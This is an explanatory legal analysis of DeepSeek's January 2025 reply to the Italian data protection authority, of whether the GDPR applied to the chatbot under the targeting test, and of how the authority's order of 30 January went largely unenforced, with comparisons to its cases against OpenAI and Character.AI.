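# DeepSeek's January 2025 Reply to the Italian Data Protection Authority

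## What did the Italian regulator ask, and what did DeepSeek answer?

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot how they handled personal data. They replied within about a day that they had not entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante rejected this reply and ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Neither side appears to have published the reply, so nearly everything known about it comes from the Garante.

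### The chatbot, the companies and the regulator

DeepSeek is a chatbot that runs on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to answer what a user types. The company behind it began in 2023 under Liang Wenfeng, with money from the hedge fund High-Flyer. People in Italy could use its web chat from 2 November 2023, and its mobile app became available worldwide on 15 January 2025. Both dates come from a filing DeepSeek made in September 2025 to Italy's competition and consumer protection authority, the AGCM, as summarised in the authority's decision that December (AGCM, 2025).

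DeepSeek released a new model, R1, on 20 January, and by 27 January its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. That day the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion, or 17%, of its market value. The Reuters Institute, in *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* (2025), called this the greatest one-day loss of any company in history. The Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January.

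Two companies ran the service. According to the AGCM, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. develops AI services, and its subsidiary, Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd., supplies the app's technology and the language model's basic algorithms. DeepSeek had no premises outside China. Its privacy policy named both firms (from here on, "the Companies") as providing and controlling the service. Two consumer organisations, Altroconsumo and Euroconsumers, quoted that passage in their complaint to the Garante, *Notification pursuant to Article 144 of the Code* (2025).

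The Garante dates from 1997. In January 2025 its four board members were Pasquale Stanzione (president), Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza. A Reuters factbox on the DeepSeek request said the Garante intervened more often than similar bodies in many other EU countries. Two years earlier, it had briefly banned ChatGPT. The main law it enforces is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, which covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. Most of the duties in that law fall on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to use the data.

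Article 58(1) of the GDPR lets a national authority order a controller to provide the information it needs, and Article 31 requires the controller to cooperate. When a company has a base in the EU, the authority in that country normally takes the lead, which is why Ireland's regulator handles most of the large American internet firms. DeepSeek had no EU base, so each national authority could act on its own. But these powers apply only to controllers covered by the GDPR, so a company that denies being covered is in effect also denying that it has to answer the authority.

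### The request of 28 January

The Garante's letter has the register number 10841/25. The Garante made public what it had asked in a press release the same day, *IA* (2025), whose title is the Italian abbreviation for AI.

The Garante asked the Companies and their affiliates to confirm which personal data they collected and from what sources. A chatbot's data come from the sign-up form, the user's conversations and the user's device, and some may also come from sources the user has never heard of.

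The regulator also asked for the purposes of the processing and its legal basis. Under Article 6 of the GDPR, each purpose needs a legal basis, such as consent, the performance of a contract or the controller's own legitimate interests. A contract with the user might justify using a typed question to produce an answer, but it would not obviously justify keeping that question to train the next model.

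The regulator then asked whether the data was stored on servers in China. DeepSeek had already told users in its privacy policy that it was, as Smalley noted in *Italy blocks Chinese AI tool DeepSeek over privacy concerns*. Confirmation still mattered because the GDPR sets conditions for sending personal data outside the EU. Data can go to countries whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate, but the Commission had made no such finding for China. Altroconsumo and Euroconsumers added that DeepSeek had not mentioned any of the usual alternatives in its policy, such as standard contractual clauses.

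The remaining questions concerned training. The Garante asked what kind of information the Companies used to train the AI system and, if they collected personal data by web scraping (the automated copying of web pages in bulk), how they had informed registered and unregistered users. Unregistered people are harder to inform because someone whose name appears on a scraped page may never have opened DeepSeek, where the company could have shown them a notice.

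The Companies had 20 days to reply, which would have run to about 17 February. The Garante said it asked because of a potentially high risk to the data of "millions of people" in Italy, but it gave no count of Italian users. In *DeepSeek blocked on Apple and Google app stores in Italy*, Pollina reported for Reuters that Stanzione also raised concerns with the press about safeguards for minors, bias, and interference in elections. None of these concerns is in the published list of questions.

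The consumer organisations' complaint is also dated 28 January and raises many of the same issues, with more on profiling and children. The organisations asked the Garante to impose an urgent, temporary restriction on DeepSeek's data processing. The Garante did not mention the complaint in its press release or its later decision, so it is unclear whether the complaint influenced its actions.

### The reply

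The fullest public account of the reply is in the Garante's decision of 30 January, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ("the order"), which newspapers called a "block" or a "ban". According to the order, the Companies declared that they had not entered the Italian market or planned to enter it, that they had removed the DeepSeek app from the local app stores, and that, in their view, the GDPR did not apply to their processing of personal data.

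In the sentence about the stores, the Garante inserted the word "Italian" in square brackets, marked as an editor's addition. This suggests that the Companies wrote only "local" stores, and that the Garante was following their wording fairly closely here. This evidence is weak, but little else is available.

The statements about the market and the app seem slightly inconsistent, since a company can only remove an app from a store that has been offering it. They are consistent if "entering the market" meant deliberately launching in Italy, rather than having an app that could be downloaded there as it could everywhere else. That does not settle whether the GDPR allows this distinction. The Garante had no doubt that the Companies were offering the service to people in Italy.

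The reply answered almost none of the request. According to the Garante, the Companies gave no usable answer about what data they collected, why, or on what legal basis. In its order, the Garante treated their failure to clarify "the main aspects" of the processing as a breach of the duty to cooperate, though that phrase means they may have clarified something minor. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*, gave the categories of data, the purposes and the legal bases as examples of what the Companies had failed to explain.

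DeepSeek's privacy policy partly answered some of these points. It disclosed the storage in China and named purposes, although Altroconsumo and Euroconsumers considered labels such as "analytics" and "security" far too general to satisfy the GDPR. The public record of the exchange contains no answer about scraping or how people without an account were to learn of it. The closest DeepSeek came to an answer on training data was eight months later, when it told a different authority, the AGCM, that it trained its models on several datasets publicly available online. That case concerned chatbot errors, not privacy, and the statement does not settle whether the datasets held personal data or who had collected them.

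### Two official versions of the same letter

The Garante also described the reply in a press release on 30 January, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), calling its content "entirely unsatisfactory". Most early news coverage drew on the press release, which differs from the order on several points.

| | Press release | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the reply | "Received today", so 30 January | 29 January, register no. 11349/25 |
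| Presence in Italy | The Companies "do not operate in Italy" | They had not entered the Italian market and had not planned to |
| Applicable law | "European legislation" does not apply to them | The GDPR does not apply to their processing of personal data |
| The app | Not mentioned | Removed from the local stores |

The difference over Italy matters most. Users in Italy could easily have disproved "We do not operate in Italy", because the web chat still worked there. "We have not entered the Italian market" is a claim about commercial intentions, which a lawyer could at least try to defend. Someone who reads only the press release will think the Companies denied something plainly visible, when they may have made a narrower point.

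The order is a better source than the press release, which summarizes the same events in a few lines for journalists. The order is the board's formal act, signed by the president, the rapporteur and the secretary general, and it cites the reply by its register number. The Companies could have challenged it in court, so the Garante had reason to describe their position carefully.

The two dates may be compatible. On the afternoon of 29 January, Stanzione still spoke of the reply as yet to come. "Now the company has 20 days to respond", he said in ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025), time-stamped 16:34. Perhaps the letter arrived later that day and reached the board only on the 30th. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same office gave two dates.

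The order and its English translation each contain an error, though neither affects the account of DeepSeek's reply. The order dates the latest update of DeepSeek's privacy policy to 5 December 2025, more than ten months after the order itself; the Garante presumably meant 2024. The English translation omits the Beijing company from the passage declaring the processing unlawful, while the Italian original names both companies.

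### Who removed the app?

On Wednesday 29 January, the day after the request, people in Italy could no longer find DeepSeek in Apple's or Google's app store. Apple's store listed the app as "currently not available in the country or area you are in", and Google's listed the download as not supported in Italy. Pollina reported that the app still seemed to work for Italians who had already installed it, and that people in other EU countries and in Britain could still download it.

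It was not publicly known whether Apple, Google or DeepSeek had removed the app, or whether the regulator had prompted the removal. Stanzione said the news was only a few hours old and he could not tell whether it was "due to us or not".

The reply partly settled this, because the Companies said they had removed the app themselves. On 30 January the Garante found that the app was gone from both stores and that the QR code on DeepSeek's website, which led to the stores, no longer gave access to it. DeepSeek repeated the claim in its filing to the AGCM. According to the AGCM's summary, the company removed the app voluntarily "after 29 January". Taken literally, that is a day too late, because the press had found the app missing on the 29th.

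The order of 30 January notes that the app had already been removed and that the Companies had already told the Garante so. The Garante's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), its report on the year's work, nevertheless describes the removal as partial compliance with that order, which cannot be right if the order is accurate. The Companies may well have acted because of the Garante's request, and the timing suggests this, but no statement of their reasons is public.

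### What a paraphrase cannot show

DeepSeek made no public statement at the time that clarifies its answer. It did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on 30 January, as Rossi reported in *Italy's regulator blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek on data protection*, and Smalley got no response either. The AGCM's summary of the September filing is the closest thing to DeepSeek's own account, and it covers only the removal of the app in this episode.

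Members of the Garante's board made the claim sound stronger when they described the reply. According to Italpress, in *DeepSeek, Scorza (Garante Privacy) "Regole valgono per tutti i Paesi"*, Scorza said in a television interview that the Companies had answered after two days, saying simply that they had no plans to be present in Italy and "did not recognise our jurisdiction". According to the Indian news site Madhyamam Online, Ghiglia said DeepSeek had claimed that Italian rules did not bind it and that it had no obligation to provide further information.

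Arguing that the GDPR does not cover an activity is an ordinary legal defence, which a company can put to the authority that disagrees with it, whereas refusing to recognise the authority's jurisdiction sounds like defiance. The Companies may have written both. It is just as possible that Scorza and Ghiglia inferred the refusal from a denial that the GDPR applied, since the Garante's power to demand answers from DeepSeek rested on that law. Scorza also said that the Garante would "take a step back" if it were true that DeepSeek was not operating in Italy and did not intend to.

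Without the letter, it is impossible to tell which reading is fair, whether the Companies offered to do anything about the web chat, or whether they asked for more time. Most importantly, the Garante recorded their conclusion that the GDPR did not apply, but not their reasons. The letter may contain an argument about what counts as offering a service to people in the EU, or only a single sentence on the matter.

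## Did EU data protection law apply to DeepSeek?

The GDPR probably applied to DeepSeek in January 2025, at least from the day its app appeared in the Italian app stores. The Garante rejected the Companies' claim that "we do not operate in Italy" in two sentences, but they could have made a better argument using the facts that DeepSeek gave the AGCM in September 2025.

### The targeting test

A company with an office or other stable base in the EU falls under the GDPR for whatever it does in connection with that base. DeepSeek had no such base, so whether the GDPR applied depended on Article 3(2). That article covers a controller outside the EU that processes the data of people in the EU, if the processing relates to one of two activities. Point (a), the targeting test, covers offering those people goods or services, whether or not they pay. Point (b) covers monitoring their behaviour, as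 far as that behaviour takes place in the EU.

Article 3(2) of the GDPR can apply to DeepSeek even if the company has no office, staff or revenue in Europe, and a free chatbot counts as a service, as a paid one does. The article protects users who are in the EU, whatever their nationality, so it covers a Chinese student using DeepSeek in Bologna but not an Italian using it in Shanghai.

Recital 23 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) limits when the law applies to companies outside the EU. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles that explain the articles' purpose. Under recital 23, it must be "apparent" that the company "envisages" offering services to people in at least one EU country. It is not enough that people in Milan can open its website, or that the site gives an email address or uses the language of the company's own country.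 Without this limit, the GDPR would apply to almost any website that someone in Europe opened.

In its Guidelines 3/2018, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) interprets Article 3(2)(a) as covering services that intentionally target people in the EU, but not those that reach them "inadvertently or incidentally". The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Garante sits on the board that adopted them, along with the EU's other national data protection authorities.

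One of the board's examples is a service that works in the EU without coming under the GDPR. An Australian company offers news and video only to people in Australia, and subscribers must have an Australian phone number. A subscriber goes to Germany on holiday and keeps using the service there. The company is now processing the data of someone in the EU, but the GDPR does not apply because the company offered the service only to people in Australia. Someone living in Germany with only a German number could not have subscribed. In late January 2025, by contrast, people living in Italy could download DeepSeek from the Italian app stores.

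### Evidence of an intention

Much of the board's list of relevant evidence comes from a 2010 ruling of the EU Court of Justice, *Pammer* and *Hotel Alpenhof*. The Court was deciding the related question of when a trader "directs" its activity to a consumer's country, so that the consumer can rely on the courts there. In one of the two disputes, a man living in Germany had found and booked an Austrian hotel over the internet.

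The Court held that the trader must have shown, before the contract, an intention to do business with consumers in other EU countries, including the customer's own. It held that a website is not directed at a country merely because people there can open it, and that customers' ability to conclude the contract on the site is not decisive either. But the trader need not have done much business abroad. The Court pointed out that the European Parliament had rejected wording that would have required a trader to target other countries "in a substantial way". The EDPB notes that "directing" an activity is not quite the same as "offering" a service, but considers the ruling a useful guide.

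The list is open-ended, and several of its items prove little alone. The main ones apply to DeepSeek roughly as follows.

| Possible evidence | DeepSeek up to 30 January 2025 | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising or paid search results aimed at an EU country | No advertising in Italy, according to DeepSeek | The Companies |
| A language other than that of the company's own country, especially an EU language | Terms and privacy policy in English only | Unclear |
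| A currency used in the EU | None, since the service was free | Neither |
| A web address outside the home country's domain | ".com", not China's ".cn" | The Garante, slightly |
| Naming an EU country in connection with the service | App listed in the Italian stores until about 29 January | The Garante, if a store listing counts |

### The best case for the Companies

DeepSeek told the AGCM that its services were free and that it had run no promotional campaigns in Italy, but had only posted news on its official accounts on X, Discord and LinkedIn. The lack of advertising helps DeepSeek under Article 3(2), since advertising in a country is about the clearest sign that a company wants customers there. It doesn't help that the services were free or that DeepSeek had no premises outside China.

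The site's language also helps the Companies' case. The Garante found that the privacy policy was only in English. According to the AGCM, so were the terms of use and the warning under the chat box, which stayed in English even when someone with an Italian internet address typed a question in Italian. When DeepSeek later promised Italian terms, the AGCM remarked that they would be the site's first adaptation to any country. The Companies can therefore fairly argue that they had not singled out any country.

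English is not the usual language of China, though, so DeepSeek could not dismiss its use of English as use of its home language. English is also an official language in Ireland and Malta. But a company would use English to address the whole world, so DeepSeek's use of it is reasonable evidence that the company wanted users outside China, though poor evidence that it wanted them in Italy.

The EDPB example most useful to DeepSeek concerns a university in Zurich that takes online applications for a master's degree. Anyone with a bachelor's degree and enough German and English may apply. The university does not specifically advertise to students at EU universities, and it accepts payment only in Swiss francs. The board concludes that the GDPR does not cover the selection process, even when students in the EU apply, because the university does not distinguish them from other applicants. It reaches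 the opposite conclusion about the university's summer courses, which are advertised in Germany and Austria. DeepSeek could argue that its chatbot resembles the master's programme because it was available worldwide and was not aimed at people in Italy.

This comparison fits the web chat fairly well for the period from November 2023 to mid-January 2025, before the app came out. However, a master's student in Zurich normally has to go to Zurich, whereas DeepSeek supplied its whole service, on a continuing basis, to people in Italy. Taken far enough, the argument would also mean that an offer to everyone never counts as an offer to people in the EU. A company could then avoid the GDPR by treating all countries alike, which would be easiest for the services with the widest reach.

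### The app

The app is harder for the Companies to explain. DeepSeek withdrew it from the Italian stores about two weeks after its worldwide release, and only after the Garante's request. ANSA reported that it topped the downloads list in the hours before its removal. That popularity makes "incidental" a less natural description of its use, though it does not prove intention.

A website is open to every country unless someone blocks it, but an app appears in a national store because the developer has released it there. According to Apple's help page *Manage availability for your app on the App Store*, as it stood in 2026, developers can release an app in all 175 countries and regions that have a store or in a selection of them. If the form worked the same way in January 2025, DeepSeek may have listed its app in Italy by choosing all countries, without selecting Italy individually.

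That click would still have been a decision to supply the app in every EU country, made by someone who could have left them out. This seems to be more than the "mere accessibility" that recital 23 excludes, and it is the main reason to think the GDPR applied. It is not conclusive, because the EDPB's list does not mention app stores. In another of the EDPB's examples, an American tourist downloads a US news app while travelling in Europe, and the GDPR does not apply to the app's maker. But that app's terms of use and dollar-only prices made it clear that the company was addressing only the American market. Nothing in the public record suggests a similar restriction in DeepSeek's terms.

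Completing Apple's trader form for an app listing is not evidence either way of a plan to serve Europe. Apple requires developers to state whether they are "traders" under EU law even if they do not distribute apps in the EU, as it explains in *Manage European Union Digital Services Act trader requirements*.

If DeepSeek had offered its service in Italy, withdrawing the app did not end its duties over data it had already collected. The EDPB looks at whether the person was in the EU when the service was offered, however long the offer lasted. Storing data counts as processing, so if someone in Turin typed a question on 20 January and DeepSeek still held it in February, that storage was processing related to a service offered in Italy.

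The withdrawal also did not stop the service. Apple says that when a developer removes an app from a country's store, people there who already have it keep receiving updates and can normally download it again. According to the Garante's order, the website was still open on 30 January and existing accounts still worked. A notice on the site said that registration "may be busy" because of "large-scale malicious attacks", and that registered users could log in as normal. The stated reason was unrelated to Italy, so the notice is not evidence that DeepSeek was trying to keep Italian users out.

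The withdrawal can support either side on whether the Companies intended to serve Italy. A company that never meant to do so might well leave the stores as soon as a regulator wrote to it. But the Companies' quick exit also suggests that they could have excluded Italy from the start.

### "We have not entered the Italian market"

The Companies' statement was an incomplete legal answer. Entering a market is not part of the test in Article 3(2), and a company can offer a service in a country without a launch, a local team or a business plan. Their further statement that they had not planned to enter Italy is more relevant because intention matters, but the intention has to be apparent from the outside. A regulator or court would therefore give more weight to where DeepSeek released its app than to its later description of its plans.

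The statement was also too narrow because it covered only Italy. The GDPR applies if a company offers its service to people in the EU, and Pollina reported on 29 January that users in other EU countries could still download the app. The Garante recorded the Companies as claiming that the GDPR was irrelevant to DeepSeek's processing as a whole. That would not follow even if DeepSeek had never intended to serve Italy. To support the claim, the Companies needed to say the same about the other 26 member states.

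The EDPB accepts that the GDPR may apply to some of a company's processing and not to the rest. In theory, then, DeepSeek could have argued more narrowly that it offered its service in Germany but not in Italy, and that its handling of Italian users' data was unrelated to the German offer. That would have been easier to believe if DeepSeek had treated the two countries differently before the Garante wrote to it.

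### How the Garante reached its finding

The Garante wrote in its order that the Companies "unquestionably" offered the service to people in the EU, specifically in Italy, and that Article 3(2)(a) therefore applied. It gave no other reasoning and did not mention recital 23, the EDPB's guidelines or any of the factors in them. Just before this passage, the order gives the results of the Garante's checks on 30 January. The working accounts are of some use as evidence, but recital 23 treats a reachable website as insufficient.

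The Garante could have made a stronger argument by citing the app's two weeks in the Italian stores, but it did not. It also criticised the privacy policy for being only in English, without discussing how the lack of an Italian version supports the Companies' claim that the law did not apply to them. The Garante's haste may partly explain these omissions.

In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) was almost as brief about the same app but gave reasons. DeepSeek offered the app in the German stores with a German description, and people could use it in German. The description is good evidence because it addresses German speakers before they download the app. The chatbot's ability to answer in German is weaker evidence, since a language model learns many languages from its training text whether or not its maker plans to offer it where people speak them. Neither fact can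 replace evidence about Italy in January. Apple's store page for the app, *DeepSeek*, listed Italian among 72 languages by April 2026, but that was more than a year after the order.

The Garante did not rely on the monitoring rule in Article 3(2)(b). That rule is attractive to a regulator because its text does not expressly require an intention to target people in the EU. In one of the EDPB's examples, a US company comes under the GDPR because people in the EU use its health app, which records their sleep, weight and heartbeat and gives them daily advice. But the EDPB does not count all online data collection as monitoring. It considers the company's purpose, especially whether the company goes on to analyse people's behaviour or build profiles of them. The Garante had asked DeepSeek about its purposes and received no usable answer, so it would have had trouble proving monitoring.

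### Other lawyers and the courts

Lawyers who have written about the order mostly accept its conclusion without testing it. Adriano D'Ottavio of Bird & Bird wrote that the Companies' position conflicted with the evidence the Garante had gathered. He attributed the finding to people still being able to use the website, which is the weakest support for it. Romano writes in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* that the GDPR applied because the case involved the personal data of Italian citizens. Citizenship is irrelevant to whether the GDPR applies, and the EDPB states explicitly that processing the data of someone in the EU is not sufficient without targeting people there.

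Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, are more dismissive of the Companies. They write that the Companies claimed "unpersuasively" that EU law did not apply, and they advise AI developers that "jurisdictional denials rarely succeed". However, their account of the Italian case repeats the Garante's finding without going through the recital 23 factors. Their advice is sensible as a prediction of how regulators will react, but it does not show that DeepSeek was wrong in law.

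No court appears to have ruled on the question. The Companies had 60 days from receiving the order, the time limit for parties based abroad, to challenge it in an Italian court. There is no public sign that they did. Christakis and Raj mention no judgment in their account of the Italian case, and in January 2026 they described the ban as still in force.

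## What did the Garante order, and did it stop the service?

The Garante's order of 30 January 2025 declared DeepSeek's processing of personal data unlawful, but it did not stop the service. People in Italy could still use the website and the copies of the app already on their phones. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Garante has fined the Companies or closed its investigation.

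### The violations

The Garante found breaches of Articles 6, 12, 13, 14, 27, 31 and 32 of the GDPR, and of the users' rights in its Chapter III. The order covers each finding in about a sentence. The Garante's main evidence was the Companies' reply and DeepSeek's privacy policy of December 2024.

The finding under Article 31, the duty to cooperate, concerns the reply itself. The Garante had given the Companies 20 days to answer and made this finding after two, so they could still have sent more. But they had just denied that the GDPR applied to them, so they were unlikely to follow up with a list of their legal bases, and the Garante had little reason to wait. According to its annual report, the Garante held in a telemarketing case that April that a company must cooperate even if it denies any involvement in the conduct in question. That case concerned a similar duty in Article 157 of the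 Italian privacy code, and the same reasoning would cover DeepSeek if the GDPR applied.

Articles 12 to 14 set out what a controller must tell people about the use of their data, and how. The Garante found the policy incomplete and objected that it was only in English. Article 12 requires clear and plain language but does not specify which language to use. Romano argues that users cannot validly consent to a policy they do not understand, so it must be available in the language of the country where the company provides the service. That is sensible for a service aimed at Italy, but harder to demand of a website that makes no distinction between countries. The Garante did not specify what was missing from the policy, apart from the legal bases. It cited Article 14, which covers data obtained from someone other than the user, but did not mention web scraping, which it had asked about two days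 earlier.

The finding under Article 6 is weaker. The Garante objected that the policy did not give a precise legal basis for each use of the data. But Article 13 requires a controller to state its legal bases, while Article 6 requires it to have them, and a company can have a valid basis without publishing it. The Garante could have dealt with this by also citing Article 5(2), which requires a controller to be able to prove that it complies, but for this finding the DeepSeek order cites only Article 6. In its 2024 decision against OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, the Garante cited both articles because OpenAI had not proved that it identified a legal basis before training its models, according to the summary of the charges by the Rome court that reviewed the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

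Chapter III sets out users' rights, such as the rights to see, correct and delete their data. The Garante inferred this breach from the missing information and did not identify any user whose request DeepSeek had refused. The inference is somewhat persuasive because certain rights depend on the legal basis for processing. For example, people have a right to object to processing based on a company's legitimate interests, but not to processing needed to perform a contract, so someone who doesn't know the basis cannot tell whether they may object. Still, Articles 12 to 14 are part of Chapter III, so the finding partly counts the same failing twice.

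The Garante treated the storage of users' data in China as a breach of Article 32, which requires security measures that suit the risk, such as encryption. It took the location from the privacy policy and did not say which measure was missing. Romano instead discusses the storage under Articles 45 and 46, which govern transfers of data outside the EU, and notes that the Garante took no position on them. The complaint from Altroconsumo and Euroconsumers also began with international transfers. The transfer rules seem a more natural fit, since much of the concern about China is that the state can demand the data, and ordinary security measures do little about that. The Garante may have avoided them because DeepSeek's users send their data to China themselves, and it is debatable whether this counts as a transfer under the GDPR.

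The Garante also found that the Companies had not appointed an EU representative, which Article 27 requires of most companies that fall under Article 3(2). A representative answers questions from authorities and users on the company's behalf and helps keep records of the company's data processing. This is the simplest finding because it doesn't require judging the quality of a policy or the security of a server.

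### A definitive order before the investigation

Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR allows an authority to impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". The Garante imposed a definitive limitation "as a matter of urgency", pending the completion of an investigation that, according to its press release, it opened at the same time. An authority would normally investigate before making a definitive order.

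The Garante has usually described its urgent measures against AI services as temporary. It did so with the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, with ChatGPT the following month, and in October 2025 with Clothoff, an app from a company in the British Virgin Islands that makes fake nude images of real people. It did not explain why it called the limitation on DeepSeek "definitive" instead. Perhaps the word meant only that the limitation had no end date. The Garante reserved "any other decision" for the end of the investigation, which would leave room for a fine or further orders.

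The choice of word made little practical difference, but the speed of the decision could have mattered in court. In the OpenAI case, the Garante notified the company of the alleged violations in January 2024, received its written defence in March, held a hearing in April and adopted its decision in November. With DeepSeek, it went from its first questions to a declaration of unlawfulness in two days. An urgent temporary measure would have been easier to defend on that timetable. The lack of a proper chance to respond would probably have been one of the Companies' better arguments in an appeal, although they made little use of the chance they had.

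The Garante warned the Companies that if they disobeyed, they could face a criminal penalty under Article 170 of the Italian privacy code and a fine under Article 83(5)(e) of the GDPR. The fine could be up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It would be harder to collect than to impose, because the Garante would probably have needed help from the Chinese authorities to reach DeepSeek's money in China.

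### Delivering the order to Beijing

The limitation took effect when the Companies received the order. According to the annual report, the Garante asked the Italian embassy in Beijing to help deliver it formally. The embassy passed the order to the Chinese foreign ministry, but warned that it could not guarantee that the Chinese authorities would deliver the order or even reply.

The Garante concluded from the Companies' conduct that they had received the order. It cited the removal of the app, but this is poor evidence because the app was removed before the order. It also reported that the Companies had been in contact and had said it was technically impossible to block access to the service from Italy. This is better evidence, but the annual report doesn't give a date for the exchange.

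The Companies had 60 days to appeal from the day they received the order. Without proof of delivery, it is hard to say when that period ended, and the Companies might argue that it never began. In its annual report, the Garante mentions that Replika's operator challenged a decision against it, but mentions no such challenge in its account of DeepSeek, which suggests the Companies had not appealed by the time the Garante wrote the report.

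The claim of technical impossibility is doubtful as stated. A website can estimate a visitor's country from their IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection, and block those who appear to be in Italy. DeepSeek later promised the AGCM that it would show Italian terms of use to people with Italian IP addresses, which requires it to recognise them. Some users would get round a block with a VPN, a service that hides their location, and the Companies may have meant only that they could not keep everyone out. But blocking most users would have brought them much closer to compliance. The Companies would also have had to stop using the data they already held about people in Italy, which blocking new visits would not have achieved.

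### Why the website stayed open

The Garante addressed the order only to the two Companies. It did not order internet providers to block the website, and it had no power to do so. The order could stop the service only if the Companies obeyed it.

Longo's 2025 article in Il Sole 24 Ore, *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*, reported that the website and installed copies of the app still worked. A month before the article, the Garante had written to AIIP, an association of internet providers, to point out the Companies' offence. It did not explicitly ask AIIP to block the service, because Italian law gave it no basis for such a request. AIIP said it was open to dialogue but blocked nothing, because it had no obligation to act.

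Even if AIIP had cooperated, the block would have had large gaps, because TIM, WindTre and Fastweb, some of Italy's biggest providers, are not members. The letter looks more like a way of showing that the Garante could not shut off DeepSeek than a serious attempt to do so.

The Garante told the newspaper that it could not enforce its measures without a way to block an unlawful service. Italian law obliges providers to block sites for illegal betting and copyright infringement, including pirated football streams, but there was no equivalent for privacy. Longo reported that the Garante was considering asking Parliament for a law and was meanwhile seeking help from AGCom, Italy's communications regulator. AGCom enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, which does not deal directly with privacy.

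In November 2025, AGCom told the AGCM, the competition authority, that DeepSeek's chatbot worked like a search engine and came under the DSA, and it reserved the right to act on any breaches. Its listed concerns were the clarity of terms and the deception of users, so even successful action might not have resolved the Garante's complaints. The AGCM disagreed that the DSA clearly applied, and its officials tested the chatbot to support their case.

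Those tests are also the best official evidence that the service still worked more than ten months after the order. On 10 December 2025 the officials typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"), and DeepSeek answered in Italian that it was well and ready to help. Google returned results about a song by Dalida for the same greeting, which the AGCM took as a sign that DeepSeek was not simply a search engine. The officials also asked DeepSeek to explain Pythagoras' theorem. The AGCM did not comment on the Garante's order that the Companies stop processing the data of people in Italy.

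### ChatGPT and Character.AI

The Garante got a much quicker result from OpenAI in 2023. On 30 March, after press reports of a data breach at ChatGPT on 20 March, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI supplied information and offered to cooperate, and on 11 April the Garante suspended the ban, subject to several conditions, including a publicity campaign in the Italian media about ChatGPT's use of data. ChatGPT returned after OpenAI made its privacy policy and its opt-out form for users' content easier to find and added a form for people in the EU to refuse the use of their personal data in training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

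OpenAI cooperated in 2023 because it had more reason to than DeepSeek did, not because the Garante was better able to force a shutdown. OpenAI had introduced a paid subscription in February and set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the ban, so it had a European business to protect. DeepSeek's chatbot was free, and the Companies had no European office. Longo similarly says that large American firms tend to comply, if slowly, because they earn so much in Europe.

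The Garante fined OpenAI even though the company had cooperated. The €15 million fine, announced in December 2024 in a decision dated 2 November, was for failings that included not reporting the 2023 breach to the Garante, poor information for users and a lack of age checks. The court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. It held that the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish data protection authority once that authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU base in February 2024. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

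The judgment therefore does not show that OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, Christakis and the legal scholar Giulio Monga stress that the court never examined that question. OpenAI had also argued that the Garante gave inadequate reasons for applying the targeting test to ChatGPT from its launch in November 2022. The court did not need to rule on that argument, so the judgment does not clarify the rule at the centre of the DeepSeek dispute.

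In *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Cross-Border Data Forum called the OpenAI decision the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind in Europe. This seems slightly too strong, since the Garante had also concluded its investigation of Replika in April 2025, although the company then went to court. Either way, the Garante had achieved little through its cases against chatbots by the spring of 2026.

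On 9 July 2026 the Garante announced a more modest result, a fine of €158,000 for Character Technologies, the American company behind Character.AI, where users create virtual characters and chat with them. The Garante found faults in the information for users, the safeguards for minors and the age checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The company had also been late in assessing the risks of its data processing and appointing an EU representative.

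Character Technologies did appoint a representative, though late, which matters for a comparison with DeepSeek. The Garante was fining a company that had at least partly accepted its rules. The fine was about 1% of the Garante's earlier fine against OpenAI, and probably not a great burden. But a small fine on a company that corrects some of its faults may do more for users than a broad order that a company ignores.

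### The position in late 2026

The Garante presented its annual report for 2025 on 2 July 2026. In the report, it refers to DeepSeek as "a well-known generative AI service" without naming it, and gives the number of the order. In its press summary, *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, it names DeepSeek and opens its account of the year with the case. There it describes a decision to "limit" the processing and does not mention that the website stayed open. The Garante is more candid in the full report, where it acknowledges that the Companies complied only in part.

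The Garante's account of the case in the annual report includes no fine, final decision or order to internet providers. This may not mean the investigation has stalled, because the Garante took 26 months to get from its urgent measure against Replika to a final decision, and the DeepSeek order was only 22 months old at the end of November 2026. It is unclear whether Parliament has created the blocking power the Garante wanted. In December 2025, the AGCM still described the app as removed from the Italian stores, and it is unclear whether the app has since returned.

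The Rome judgment could affect how the investigation ends. The court relied on an EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to another authority if the company acquires a main or sole EU base in that authority's country before a final decision. If DeepSeek opened a suitable office in Ireland, for example, the Garante would probably have to hand over the rest of its case. It is less clear what would then happen to the existing limitation, which the Garante called definitive but adopted while it was still investigating.

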